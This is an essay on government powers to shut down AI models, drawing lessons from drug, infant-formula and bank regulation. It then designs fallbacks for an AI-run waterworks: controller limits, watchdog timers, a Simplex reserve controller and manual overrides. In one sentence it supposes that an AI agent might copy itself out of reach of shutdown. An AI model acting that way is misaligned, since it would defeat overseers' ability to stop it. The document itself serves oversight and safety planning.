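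The June order is good evidence for critics who fear careless use of the power to order shutdowns. Officials wrote a rule about nationality and ended up shutting down a product worldwide. They could have foreseen this by asking Anthropic whether it could tell American users from foreign ones. If they did know, they chose a global shutdown in response to a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. They also gave customers no time to prepare and the company no specific explanation.

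Officials did better once the order was in force. They worked with Anthropic on a correction, had government researchers test the new safeguards, and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, which suggests that someone had considered who needed it. But they got it back two weeks after the order, and an operator whose plant depended on the model would have needed it immediately.

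The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude was more orderly, but the department that ordered it also relied on the AI. The government gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude but gave Fable 5's customers no transition time. Urgency may explain part of the difference, since officials in June feared that attackers could use Fable 5 immediately. But people may also be more careful in deciding on a shutdown when it will affect them.

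A long phase-out protects the people who use an AI system, but officials can still order one for a bad reason. In the case of Hegseth's order, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

Two orders from one administration against one company are too few to show how governments in general behave. Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason for the June order, which could otherwise look like more punishment because Anthropic was on bad terms with the White House. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That request was gentler than a recall, because customers who have never had a model can't depend on it.

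Officials also issued both orders under older export and procurement laws. The AI Kill Switch Act sets different conditions, so the orders are a poor guide to how officials would use it.

### What a deeply embedded AI would add

None of the withdrawn AI services is known to have been controlling a plant. The closest comparison would be an AI that had chosen the chemical doses for a town's water for ten years, at a waterworks whose staff had never set a dose themselves. The June suspension probably understates the harm of losing such a system, because the suspended service's customers had not yet changed how they worked.

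The CrowdStrike outage could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the harm of withdrawing an AI. CrowdStrike's update disabled the computers themselves, whereas a plant that lost only its AI would keep its sensors, screens and ordinary controllers. But the doctors and nurses who lost their records were used to making decisions about patients and had procedures for working on paper. Plant operators who had always left the dosing to an AI might not know what dose to choose, even with every instrument working.

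Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggest using older models for business processes, since governments are more likely to order the shutdown of the newest and most powerful ones. The June order supports this, because the older Claude models stayed available. But older models are also closer to retirement, so a plant that follows the advice avoids some of the risk of losing its model suddenly and instead loses it on a known date. That is usually better if the plant can use six months to prepare.

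A planned test would give better evidence than any of these cases. K-water could turn off the dosing AI at Hwaseong during a week of muddy water, keep it ready to take over, and measure how long the crew takes to find the right dose.

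## When harm from shutdowns was used against other regulators

Long before the question arose for AI systems, officials had to decide whether to shut down drug factories, food plants and banks that people depended on. Companies and politicians often warned them that a shutdown would do more harm than letting operations continue. Three American cases help show whether such warnings weaken oversight or improve it.

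### Drug shortages and factory inspections

The University of Utah, which tracks American drug shortages, recorded 255 new ones in 2011, more than ever before. Many involved generic drugs that hospitals inject, such as anaesthetics and cancer medicines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example of the harm to patients in *Drug Shortages* (2014). When a drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma ran short, doctors gave children a substitute, and the estimated share who were free of cancer after two years fell from 88 to 75 per cent.

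In June 2012 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee blamed drug shortages on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories. Its staff report, *FDA's Contribution to the Drug Shortage Crisis* (2012), claimed that the agency's actions had "largely sparked" the shortages. Several big makers of generic injectables had shut production lines at the same time to fix faults inspectors had found. The committee's chairman, Darrell Issa, said this had shut down 30 per cent of capacity at four of the largest makers, according to the committee's *Oversight Report* (2012). Of 219 drugs in shortage that February, 128 came from at least one plant undergoing repairs. Issa also said the committee had found no shutdown linked to reports of a drug harming anyone.

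The figure of 128 drugs, or 58 per cent, does not by itself show that the repairs caused shortages. If the plants under repair made 58 per cent of all injectable drugs, they would be expected to make about 58 per cent of the scarce ones even if the repairs had no effect. The committee needed to compare drugs in shortage with drugs in good supply. The lack of reported injuries is also hard to interpret. People who receive injections in hospital are often very ill, so a doctor may blame an infection on the patient's illness rather than the drug.

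In July, the FDA's assistant commissioner for legislation, Jeanne Ireland, replied that the manufacturers had decided to stop production and that the agency had worked with each of them to avoid it. Inspectors had found glass and metal particles in some products and bacterial toxins in others, according to Gaffney (2012), in *FDA Fires Back at Legislative Critics, Blames Manufacturers for Drug Shortages*. But a company warned about glass in its vials can't freely choose whether to keep filling them, so the FDA's inspections did contribute to the stoppages, even if the agency never ordered one.

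The two sides also argued about whether the agency had become stricter. The committee's staff cited a rise in warning letters from 474 in 2010 to 673 in 2011. Ireland blamed the increase on the FDA's new tobacco centre, which she said had sent 1,040 letters in 2011. One centre can't have sent more letters than the whole agency, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. FDA officials later told GAO that letters about manufacturing quality had decreased.

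### Why one stoppage became a national shortage

GAO found that 40 per cent of the drug shortages reported between January 2011 and June 2013 resulted from quality problems and another 30 per cent from delays or a lack of capacity. A single quality problem can cause shortages in both categories. If a company closes a production line because of glass in one drug, the FDA classes the shortage of that drug as a quality problem and the shortages of other drugs from the same line as delays.

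A single production line might make 30 to 50 different drugs. Most generic injectables had three or fewer manufacturers, and only 11 of almost 900 applications for such drugs named a backup factory. Manufacturers typically held two to three months of stock, wholesalers about one month and hospitals a few weeks. Together these stocks would last perhaps four months, which should have been enough to prevent most shortages, since a competitor might need up to three months to increase production. But competitors often had no spare capacity, and hospitals that heard of a shortage bought extra, so the average shortage lasted 340 days.

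GAO also reported that so few companies may have prepared because hospitals can't easily see which maker's injections are safer. Hospitals therefore buy the cheapest, and a company that spends more on its factory can't charge for it. Manufacturers disputed this and said they were still investing. Besides the FDA, the House staff blamed limits on what Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid for drugs, as Crowell & Moring's *Congressional Report Critical of FDA Enforcement Protocol* (2012) notes. An inspector can't change how hospitals choose drugs or what Medicare pays for them. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2025) still lists weak incentives to invest in quality among the causes, and notes that other agencies can do things the FDA can't, such as buying drugs.

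### The 2012 law

Congress responded in July 2012 with the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. The Act required makers of life-supporting drugs and drugs for debilitating conditions to tell the FDA six months before they stopped or interrupted production, or as soon as possible if they couldn't give that much notice. Manufacturers could give six months' notice of a planned discontinuation, but not of an unexpected problem such as contamination. The penalty for failing to notify the FDA was also mild, since the agency would only publish its letter of complaint.

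The act also required the FDA to consider the effect on patients before acting against a manufacturer. Under the U.S. Code's *Coordination; task force and strategic plan*, officials who expect a warning letter or enforcement action to disrupt supply must first consult the agency's shortage experts. If the action could reasonably cause or worsen a shortage, they must compare the risk to patients from the shortage with the risk from the violation. They can skip the comparison when there is an imminent risk of death or serious harm to health. A company can't use the duty as a defence or ask a court to review how officials performed it.

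New shortages fell from 255 in 2011 to 195 in 2012. GAO calculated that the FDA had prevented 35 potential shortages in 2010, 89 in 2011 and 154 in 2012. The FDA sped up reviews, asked competitors to make more, and allowed imports of some foreign drugs that it had not approved for sale in the United States. But the law does not explain all of the improvement, because reports from manufacturers had already risen sixfold after President Obama issued an executive order in October 2011. They doubled after the law passed, then fell back to the earlier rate in 2013. A shortage counted as prevented could also still occur later in the same year.

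The duty to compare the risks expired in July 2017, after five years, and Congress revived it on 29 December 2022. The FDA had used similar discretion before the act. The agency has never had the power to make a company keep producing a drug or maintain a spare production line, so officials facing a shortage may still have to choose between letting a substandard factory operate and leaving patients without the medicine.

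### Do strict inspections cause shortages?

Later research seemed at first to support the House committee. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2016) found a strong association between shortages of certain injectable drugs and a warning letter to at least one factory making them. Stomberg (2016), in *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity*, also found a statistical link between shortages and FDA inspections and citations, though he advised caution because other factors probably affected shortages too.

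A badly run drug factory is more likely to fail an inspection, but it is also more likely to cause a shortage if it is never inspected. Suppose a country has 100 drug factories, of which 20 are bad. Half of the bad factories will cause a shortage if left alone, but only 30 per cent will if inspectors make them improve. Five per cent of the good factories will cause one. Inspectors cite ten of the bad factories, and three of those cause shortages. Among the other 90 factories, five bad ones and four good ones cause shortages. The shortage rate is therefore 30 per cent for cited factories and 10 per cent for the rest, even though each citation reduced the risk.

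Iris Wang, Gopesh Anand and two colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in inspection results unrelated to a factory's quality. Such differences could come from the luck of getting a strict inspector, for example, if strict inspectors were assigned at random. They concluded that the worst inspection result reduced the risk of later shortages. The reduction over the next 12 months was 96.4 per cent, according to Koon's *Study* (2025), a university news article. Factories that received only voluntary recommendations had a 77.2 per cent lower risk.

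Such large effects need confirmation, and the method fails if the chosen differences affect shortages in some other way. A bad inspection result also doesn't always stop production, so the study can't show that closing a factory is harmless. But it undermines the claim that inspectors must be lenient with bad factories to keep medicines available.

### Exemptions for banned factories

The FDA was sometimes lenient with drugmakers. In 2022 its inspectors found what looked like metal shavings on equipment at a factory in India owned by Sun Pharma. The agency banned the factory from exporting to the United States but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs for fear of shortages. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, found that over a dozen years the agency had given similar exemptions to more than 20 other factories, covering at least 150 drugs or ingredients.

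An exemption can be a sensible compromise, because patients still get an essential drug and the factory loses the rest of its American sales. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, defended the exemptions as practical and thought the drugs were safe. The agency required extra checks before shipment, sometimes by an independent laboratory. But it relied heavily on companies it had banned partly for unreliable testing, and did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself. The European Union requires drugs made in India and China to be tested in the EU.

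ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories, describing about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of these, but the FDA did not investigate whether they had, so it is not known how much harm the exemptions did.

Patients also had no chance to object, because the agency said little publicly about the exemptions. The 2012 act required an annual report to Congress on how the FDA relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but ProPublica reports that the agency first mentioned these exemptions in 2024, in a footnote. Five of Sun's drugs were still exempt two and a half years after the ban.

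The FDA had helped create its own dilemma. From the late 2000s onwards, it approved more than 250 generic drugs from Sun while inspectors were reporting violations at the company's factories. Peter Baker, a former inspector, said of such companies, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." People who want to limit dependence on AI fear that the same will happen with AI suppliers.

### The infant formula plant in Sturgis

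On 17 February 2022 the FDA warned parents not to use certain powdered infant formula from Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Abbott stopped production and recalled the products, a decision that the White House's *FDA Provides New Updates on Activities to Mitigate Infant Formula Supply Challenges* (2022) describes as voluntary. FDA tests that month had detected *Cronobacter sakazakii* in the plant, according to the Justice Department (2022). These bacteria can live in dry formula and cause fatal blood infections or meningitis in babies.

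Food Safety News' *Infant formula producer says it will reopen manufacturing facility* reported that four babies had fallen ill and two had died. Abbott (2022) stressed that federal investigators had closed their inquiry without finding a link between its formula and the illnesses. This leaves the cause uncertain and does not show that the plant was safe, since bacteria in a formula factory endanger babies even if they did not cause the earlier illnesses.

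Parents were soon driving from shop to shop looking for formula. In early May the retail data company Datasembly put the share of formula products out of stock at 43 per cent, while its competitor IRI put it at about a fifth. Supply-chain trouble had already emptied some shelves before the recall, but the closure made the shortage much worse.

Food Safety News puts Abbott's share of American powdered formula at 40 per cent. Agri-Pulse reports that the plant alone supplied around 40 per cent of American formula, which is less plausible because Abbott had other factories. Parents had few alternatives because four companies made about 90 per cent of American formula, and tariffs and FDA rules kept out most foreign brands. The federal food programme for poor mothers, which paid for about half of all formula, gave each state's contract to a single company.

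On 16 May, Abbott and the government proposed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which set the conditions for reopening. Abbott had to hire an outside expert, draw up plans to control bacteria under the FDA's supervision, and accept regular evaluations. It said it could restart within two weeks of FDA approval, but formula would take another six to eight weeks to reach the shops. Even with immediate approval, the formula would have arrived about five months after the February warning. Abbott restarted the plant on 4 June, but a storm flooded it within two weeks and stopped production again until July.

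The FDA acted before the plant reopened. In April it let Abbott release some special formulas, case by case, to children with rare conditions who had no safe substitute. It also eased imports of ordinary formula. These measures came two months or more after production stopped, but parents needed them within weeks.

House Republicans blamed the FDA for acting too slowly, the opposite of the criticism in the drug dispute, according to the House Oversight Committee's *McClain Statement on HHS OIG Audit Revealing FDA Mishandling* (2024). The statement was about an audit by the health department's inspector general, *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*. A whistleblower had sent a complaint about the plant in February 2021, but FDA officials did not see it for more than 15 months. After a separate complaint that October, the agency took 102 days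 to inspect the plant, as CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says* reports.

An inspection in spring 2021 might have let Abbott clean one part of the factory at a time while competitors built up stocks. It might instead have led to the plant closing a year earlier, so nobody can be sure that babies would have had more formula. But because of the delay, officials lost the chance to find out which would happen while they still had time to plan.

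In December 2022, Congress again added requirements to prepare for disruptions. The act that revived the FDA's duty to compare risks also required infant formula makers to report a serious interruption in production within five business days and to write plans for handling risks to their supply, but it did not require them to keep a spare factory.

### Banks that governments feared to close

When depositors rushed to withdraw money from Continental Illinois in May 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and general creditors, regardless of the usual limits. Officials feared that the bank's failure would bring down many smaller banks that had money in it. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, told Congress in effect that the government would not let the 11 largest banks fail. Representative Stewart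 McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail".

The fear may have been exaggerated. A congressional analysis later estimated that none of the smaller banks would have failed if Continental's creditors had lost 10 per cent of their money, and that 27 would have failed if the creditors had lost 60 per cent.

In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and lending between financial companies nearly stopped. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Economists still argue about how much Lehman's closure contributed to the panic, since many other firms had also lost heavily on mortgages. But the closure did do harm, and officials became much more afraid of closing a large bank.

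That fear also protected banks that had broken the law. In 2012 American prosecutors were deciding whether to charge HSBC, a British bank that had let drug cartels launder money. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the head of the Federal Reserve to warn of the effects on financial stability. A staff report by the House Financial Services Committee later found that, partly because of such fears, Justice Department leaders had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute. HSBC paid $1.9 billion and avoided a conviction. Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that the size of some banks made prosecution difficult, though he later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute.

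Two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to American charges in 2014, and neither collapsed as a result. Officials had taken steps to ensure that the banks would not automatically lose their licences. This suggests that prosecutors could have asked regulators to do the same for HSBC before deciding that the risk was too great, though it doesn't prove that HSBC would have survived a conviction.

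### Living wills

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to make large banks safe to close. Each bank must write a resolution plan, or living will, that explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the financial system. It has to list the services others depend on, such as processing payments, and show who would keep them running.

Most of the largest American banks plan to let only the parent company go bankrupt. Its shareholders and bondholders would bear the losses, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments would stay open. This works only if the parent can send the subsidiaries enough money in time, so the banks have had to hold more cash and issue debt that can absorb losses.

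Regulators can reject a plan and, if the bank doesn't fix it, demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth or eventually order it to sell parts of its business. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. By December four had fixed theirs, but Wells Fargo had not, so the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the ban in April 2017, after Wells Fargo fixed its plan.

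Some evidence suggests that investors took the change seriously. If lenders expect a government to rescue a large bank, they charge it less interest. GAO reported in July 2014 that the largest banks had this advantage during the financial crisis, but that it had shrunk or reversed by 2013. Other reforms, such as higher capital requirements, may partly explain this.

No very large American bank with a living will has failed, so those plans are untested. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest, failed in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next. Its parent company was too small to need a living will under the rules then in force, but the bank had filed a separate plan with the FDIC three months earlier. The FDIC closed the bank, but the government protected even the deposits above the insurance limit because it feared the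 panic would spread.

Nine days later the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. Swiss officials had a resolution plan ready, and the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, later judged it a workable alternative. The Swiss officials chose a rescue instead because they feared the effects of trying the plan on a bank that size in an unstable market.

### Proportion or weakness

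The harm in these cases was often real, but the people who predicted it were sometimes wrong about its size or cause. Having few suppliers made the shortages of medicines and formula worse. Such concentration matters less in banking than one might expect, since fear can spread even from a mid-sized bank if customers think others have the same weakness.

One can read this history as regulators learning to act proportionately. The FDA now has to consider patients before it acts, and it gets earlier warning from manufacturers. Banks have to plan for their own failure. Congress did not take away the regulator's power to act in any of the three cases, and in 2012 it kept companies from using the risk of a shortage as a legal defence.

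The less flattering reading is that regulators backed down out of fear. For years, the FDA let banned factories keep selling drugs and did not routinely test those drugs. Prosecutors spared HSBC a trial because of a danger nobody had measured, and Swiss officials did not use their plan. Congress imposed most of the new duties only after the lack of preparation had hurt patients or parents, or cost taxpayers money.

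Each reading is right about a different part of the record. Lawmakers mostly responded to the argument from harm by imposing duties to prepare, while the worst leniency came from decisions officials made in private. The Sun exemptions would be easier to defend if the FDA had announced them, tested the drugs and set an end date for each exemption.

### Where AI differs

The comparison that the 2012 act requires would be much harder to make for an AI model. The FDA employs people who know what a factory's drugs are for, but one AI model can serve a waterworks, a vial inspection line and a bank at the same time. Officials might not have a list of its users or know which of them a shutdown would harm within hours.

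Substitutes for AI systems also vary much more than substitutes for drugs. A competing drug maker may need three months to increase production, even with a spare production line. Most customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could use an older model, but a model that a company has trained on its own plant's records may have no equivalent. An average over all customers would hide the fact that many lose almost nothing while a few can't manage without the system.

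A hosted AI model is also quicker to restore than a formula plant, whose customers faced months of waiting. That makes a brief precautionary stop easier to justify for AI, provided users' buffers last as long as the stop. Delaying a shutdown can also be riskier with AI than it was with the bacteria in Sturgis, because an AI agent might copy itself to where it can't be shut down.

The most important difference is that the FDA and the bank regulators already had strong legal powers when people began to cite the harm of using them, so the argument could only change how the regulators acted. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act are using the same argument to stop Congress from creating a shutdown power. If they succeed, AI companies and their customers may never face the pressure that led Congress to require notice from drug makers and living wills from banks.

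## How a plant can be built to lose its AI safely

Large American banks have to plan for their own failure. A waterworks can plan for the loss of its AI in much the same way, and most of the engineering it needs is decades old. The plan starts from the rule that takeover time T must be shorter than buffer time B. Something may go wrong during the changeover, so the designer also allows a margin M:

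T + M ≤ B.

At the invented waterworks on the night of the storm, an alarm and an alert operator might get a jar test started within 15 minutes of the AI's last message. The test takes an hour and a half and the water takes three hours to reach the filters, so T is 4 hours 45 minutes. A wrong first dose would delay the crew by another 4 hours 30 minutes, which is a sensible value for M. The plant therefore needs a buffer of 9 hours 15 minutes.

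Water that the AI dosed before it stopped will keep reaching the filters for three of those hours. The tank must supply the town for the other 6 hours 15 minutes, which at 500 m³ an hour takes 3,125 m³. With the 2,000 m³ reserve for fires, the tank should never hold less than 5,125 m³, or 64 per cent of its capacity. An AI that schedules the pumps to save electricity may run the tank lower than that unless the plant prevents it.

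### Limits on what the AI may command

The ordinary controller beneath the AI can check each command before passing it to a pump. In the invented plant, it might accept only coagulant doses between 15 and 60 milligrams a litre, and let the dose change by no more than 5 milligrams a litre every ten minutes. It could also refuse any command to stop the chlorine pump while water is flowing, or to draw the tank below 5,125 m³. These limits should be set in the controller, where neither the AI nor its vendor can change them.

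A limit can also block the right dose. Operators at Decatur raised the dose to as much as 86 milligrams in the 2011 storm, so a firm ceiling of 60 would have stopped an AI from doing the same. The controller should instead pass any dose above the ceiling to an operator to approve or reject. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* calls a person in this role a "command broker".

That briefing also describes an older form of the idea. In the 1990s, engineers working on digital upgrades for nuclear plants found that the new equipment contained too much code for anyone to prove it correct. For some systems whose failure would be disastrous, engineers put a simple logic device around the complicated one and tested the simple device completely, so that the complicated device could operate within bounds people had checked.

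### A timer that notices silence

Limits do nothing if the AI stops sending commands. To detect this, the plant needs a watchdog timer, a countdown that the AI must keep restarting. With each dose, the AI sends a number one higher than the last. The controller restarts the countdown whenever the number changes, and treats the AI as lost if the countdown reaches zero. The number has to change because a broken connection can leave the last message in the controller's memory, where a fixed "working" signal would still look normal hours later.

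Suppose the AI sends a dose every five minutes, about 105,000 a year, and the network loses one message in a thousand. A watchdog that reacts to a single missing message would cause about 105 needless handovers a year. If it waits until two messages in a row are missing, and the losses are independent, it would cause about one needless handover in ten years. Real networks often lose several messages together, so an engineer should measure the losses before choosing. Waiting for the second message delays the handover by only five minutes, which matters little when the water takes three hours to reach the filters. Where AI drives a fast motor directly, the watchdog may have to react within a fraction of a second.

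The controller can also detect some obviously faulty outputs, such as a negative dose, or one that stays exactly the same while the river turns brown. To detect a dose that is plausible but wrong, the plant needs a measurement that doesn't come from the AI.

One option is a streaming current monitor, which measures the electric charge left on dirt particles soon after the coagulant goes in. A drift in the reading suggests a wrong dose hours before cloudy water reaches the filters. The State of Oregon's *Standard Operating Procedures Needed At Surface Water Treatment Plants* lists reading this monitor and adjusting the chemicals among the procedures a plant should have in writing.

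### A simple controller in reserve

Once the plant detects the loss of its AI, something else must set the doses. The usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance controller (here the AI), a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simpler controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

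For coagulant, the simple controller could use a ten-row table that gives a dose for each range of river turbidity. It multiplies the dose by the flow and sets the pump. It may use more coagulant than the AI would, but an engineer can check the whole table in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a neural network.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on a single computer chip. The researchers ran the AI in one sealed-off compartment and put the sensors, motors, monitor and simple controller in another. The monitor could cut the AI off if it answered too late or if the machine came close to a dangerous state. They tested the design on an upright balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the backup coped with the AI's unsafe behaviour in both.

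A waterworks can't simply stop as a rover can, but the pendulum experiment shows why the timing of a switch to a simple controller matters. The researchers estimated the angles and speeds from which the simple controller could still bring the pendulum upright. Outside that range, it would probably be too late to switch.

At a waterworks, the point of no return depends mostly on how much good water is left. With 5,125 m³ in the tank, the crew can recover even if its first correction fails, but with 3,000 m³ it has only 15 minutes to spare if its first correction works. The monitor should therefore track the tank level as well as the dose, and take control of the pumps from the AI before the level gets too low.

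Plant operators who buy an AI may not know how it works inside, but they may still be able to use Simplex. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that researchers have extended Simplex to controllers whose inner workings are unknown. The monitor can assess the AI from its commands and the state of the plant.

### When to hold the last value

When a plant loses its AI, the easiest response is to leave everything as it was. This is reasonable for a short time if the last dose passed its checks and the river is steady, but it can be dangerous if the controller holds the wrong quantity constant.

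Suppose the plant treats 250 m³ an hour at night, and the AI drives the chlorine pump directly at 375 grams an hour. That gives each litre 1.5 milligrams. The water uses up 0.5, and 1.0 is left to kill germs. The AI stops at three in the morning and the pump stays at 375 grams an hour. At six, the plant raises its flow to 750 m³ an hour for the morning peak. Each litre now gets only

375 ÷ 750 = 0.5 milligrams,

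and the water uses up all of it. The town drinks undisinfected water at breakfast, although the pump has run perfectly steadily all night.

The fix is to keep the dose per litre constant, so the controller speeds up the pump when the flow rises. An even better option is to leave the pump to an ordinary feedback controller.

The controller should move to a preset value at once if the AI's last command is suspect, if the river is changing quickly, or if the AI was doing something temporary, such as adding extra chlorine before a peak. A single preset for coagulant is risky because either too much or too little can leave water cloudy. The ten-row table is safer because its preset changes with the river's condition.

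### Changing over without a jump

A standby controller can do harm in its first second. The chlorine controller uses the standard PID method, so its output is roughly

pump speed = K × gap + S,

where K is a fixed number and S is the running sum of past gaps between target and reading. Suppose the AI keeps the chlorine at 0.9 milligrams a litre while the standby controller has a target of 1.0. The controller adds that small gap to S hour after hour, though it has no control over the pump. When it finally takes over, S may be so large that the pump jumps to full speed.

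Engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*. While the AI is in charge, the standby controller keeps resetting S so that its own output matches the pump's actual speed. If the pump runs at 42 per cent and K × gap comes to 2 per cent, the controller sets S to 40 per cent. When it takes over, it starts at 42 per cent and adjusts from there.

If the AI's last setting was wrong, the controller still has to correct it after a smooth start. For example, if the AI has raised the coagulant dose to 60 milligrams a litre and the table gives 35, lowering it by 5 milligrams a litre every ten minutes takes 50 minutes. The operator should be able to override that rate limit when the dose is plainly harmful.

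### Trips and hand controls

The plant also needs protection in case the AI and its replacement are both wrong. A waterworks may not have a full safety instrumented system, but it can have a few automatic trips with their own sensors. One could send filtered water to waste whenever its turbidity exceeds 0.3 NTU. Another could stop the outlet pumps if the chlorine stays too low for ten minutes. The AI should not be able to change these thresholds or switch off the sensors.

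Some regulators already require alarms that would help if a plant lost its AI. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code, unattended treatment plants that remove contaminants that can make people ill quickly must have alarms for a failed chemical feeder, a chemical feed outside its range, a low tank and a power failure. They also need a manual that explains how operators should respond and lists a first and a second person to call. The alarms are triggered by conditions in the plant, so they work whether the cause is a broken pump or the loss of the AI.

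Finally, people must be able to run the equipment themselves. Each dosing pump needs a switch beside it that cuts out remote commands, and a dial to set its speed. The crew needs a printed copy of the dosing table and a measuring cylinder to check how much chemical the pump delivers. The switch alone is not a fallback, because operators lose skill if they never run the pumps by hand.

### A shutdown, step by step

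The table shows how these parts might work together at the invented plant. The times and owners are examples that a real plant would replace with its own.

| Time since the AI's last message | Step | Owner | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Trigger | controller | The watchdog runs out after two missed messages and sounds an alarm. |
| 10 minutes | Freeze | controller | It ignores further AI commands, holds the last dose per litre and saves the recent data. |
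| 10–15 minutes | Handover | shift operator | The operator answers the alarm, switches coagulant to the table and confirms that the ordinary controller is holding the chlorine level. |
| 15–75 minutes | First-hour checks | operator and laboratory technician | They start a jar test, test the chlorine by hand, compare two turbidity sensors and work out how long the tank will last. |
| 30 minutes | Staffing | shift supervisor | The supervisor calls in a second operator and draws up a roster for three days. |
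| 1 hour 45 minutes | New dose | shift operator | The jar test ends and the operator corrects the dose. |
| 2 hours | First decision | plant manager | The manager decides whether to continue, send water to waste or stop the plant. |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | Second decision | plant manager | Water with the new dose reaches the filters. If it is cloudy, the crew repeats the jar test. |
| 24 hours or later | Restart | plant manager and control engineer | The AI gives advice only, until the manager signs a form that returns control to it. |

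If the AI is still running but misbehaving, the operator presses a stop button, which starts the sequence at once. The controller skips the freeze and uses the table, because the last dose may be wrong.

The supervisor calls in extra operators before anyone knows whether the plant needs them, because sending them home is easier than finding them late at night.

At two hours the manager still can't tell whether the new dose works at the filters, and has only the jar test and perhaps a streaming current reading to judge by. Rules written in advance make the choice easier. The plant could continue if the filtered water's turbidity is below 0.3 NTU, the chlorine has had enough contact time and the tank holds more than 5,125 m³. If the filtered water is too cloudy, the plant sends it to waste while the town uses water from the tank.

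In the worst case, the tank will reach its fire reserve before good water arrives. The manager must then choose between cutting off the town and supplying water that may be unsafe, with a warning to boil it. Supplying the water is usually better, partly because pipes that lose pressure can draw in dirt. The manager should agree on this rule with the health authority beforehand.

Restarting the AI needs as much care as stopping it. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to set different thresholds for turning the AI off and back on. The plant might turn it off when the turbidity of the settled water rises above 2 NTU, and consider restoring it only after six hours below 1 NTU.

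In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor automatically gives control back to the AI once the system is safe and stable. That suits a robot that may have to switch controllers many times in an hour. At a waterworks, a person has time to find out why the AI stopped and whether the vendor has since changed it before giving control back.

Somebody must also have clear authority over the whole sequence, because a utility, a vendor and an installer may each think another maintains the fallback. California's rules for turning wastewater directly into drinking water, in force since October 2024, make a single agency ultimately responsible for compliance, according to WateReuse California (2024). A contract for AI could make the utility responsible in the same way.

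### What official guidance asks for

The joint principles on AI in operational technology from CISA and its Australian counterpart support most of this design. They tell operators to have a mechanism for returning any process run with AI to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for falling back to systems without AI. Operators should also include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency plans.

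The agencies also suggest that buyers ask whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor. The contract should specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over this.

All of this is voluntary, and the principles set no maximum takeover time. A plant whose crew needs 36 hours to take over could claim to have a manual fallback even if its tank lasts only six hours.

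*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, comes closer to a usable test. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to work through scenarios in which somebody has to shut down all or part of an AI system, and to compare the harm of stopping with the harm of carrying on in each. Developers must also set out who will carry out the shutdown and how, what will make up for the lost function, and what effects to expect. The plan should cover short, longer and permanent shutdowns. A waterworks that followed the guideline would have to plan for the third week without its AI as well as the first night.

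The catalogue also covers partial shutdowns, so a plant could stop the AI from controlling coagulant dosing but let it keep scheduling filter washes. If the fallback could cause damage, the developer must show that it compared several fallbacks and chose the least damaging one. Where the risk is high, Poretschkin and colleagues want a stop function that overrides everything else and stays on until somebody explicitly resets it, a rule they take from a standard for industrial robots. But they set no time limits either, and they let the developer decide which scenarios to examine.

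Formal safety standards offer less guidance so far. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, says that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report covers both the use of AI in safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment run by AI. A waterworks can use the second approach today, because its trips don't need AI. The report also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which is a reason to repeat the tests after every update.

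ISO and IEC are preparing more detailed specifications. The proposed *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems – Part 2: Guidance* again includes conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3, a companion volume of examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

### Drills with the AI off

A plant can test part of its fallback without affecting the water. While the AI runs the pumps, the standby controller can calculate the doses it would have chosen, and engineers can compare them with the AI's. If the doses are close on 340 days of the year and far apart on 25, the crew knows to practise for the conditions on those 25 days.

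Engineers can then cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging the AI's network cable, sending the controller an impossible dose or freezing a sensor reading. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to set off each detection mechanism in this way. They also want a test in the real installation, covering every relevant kind of malfunction, before the AI goes into service.

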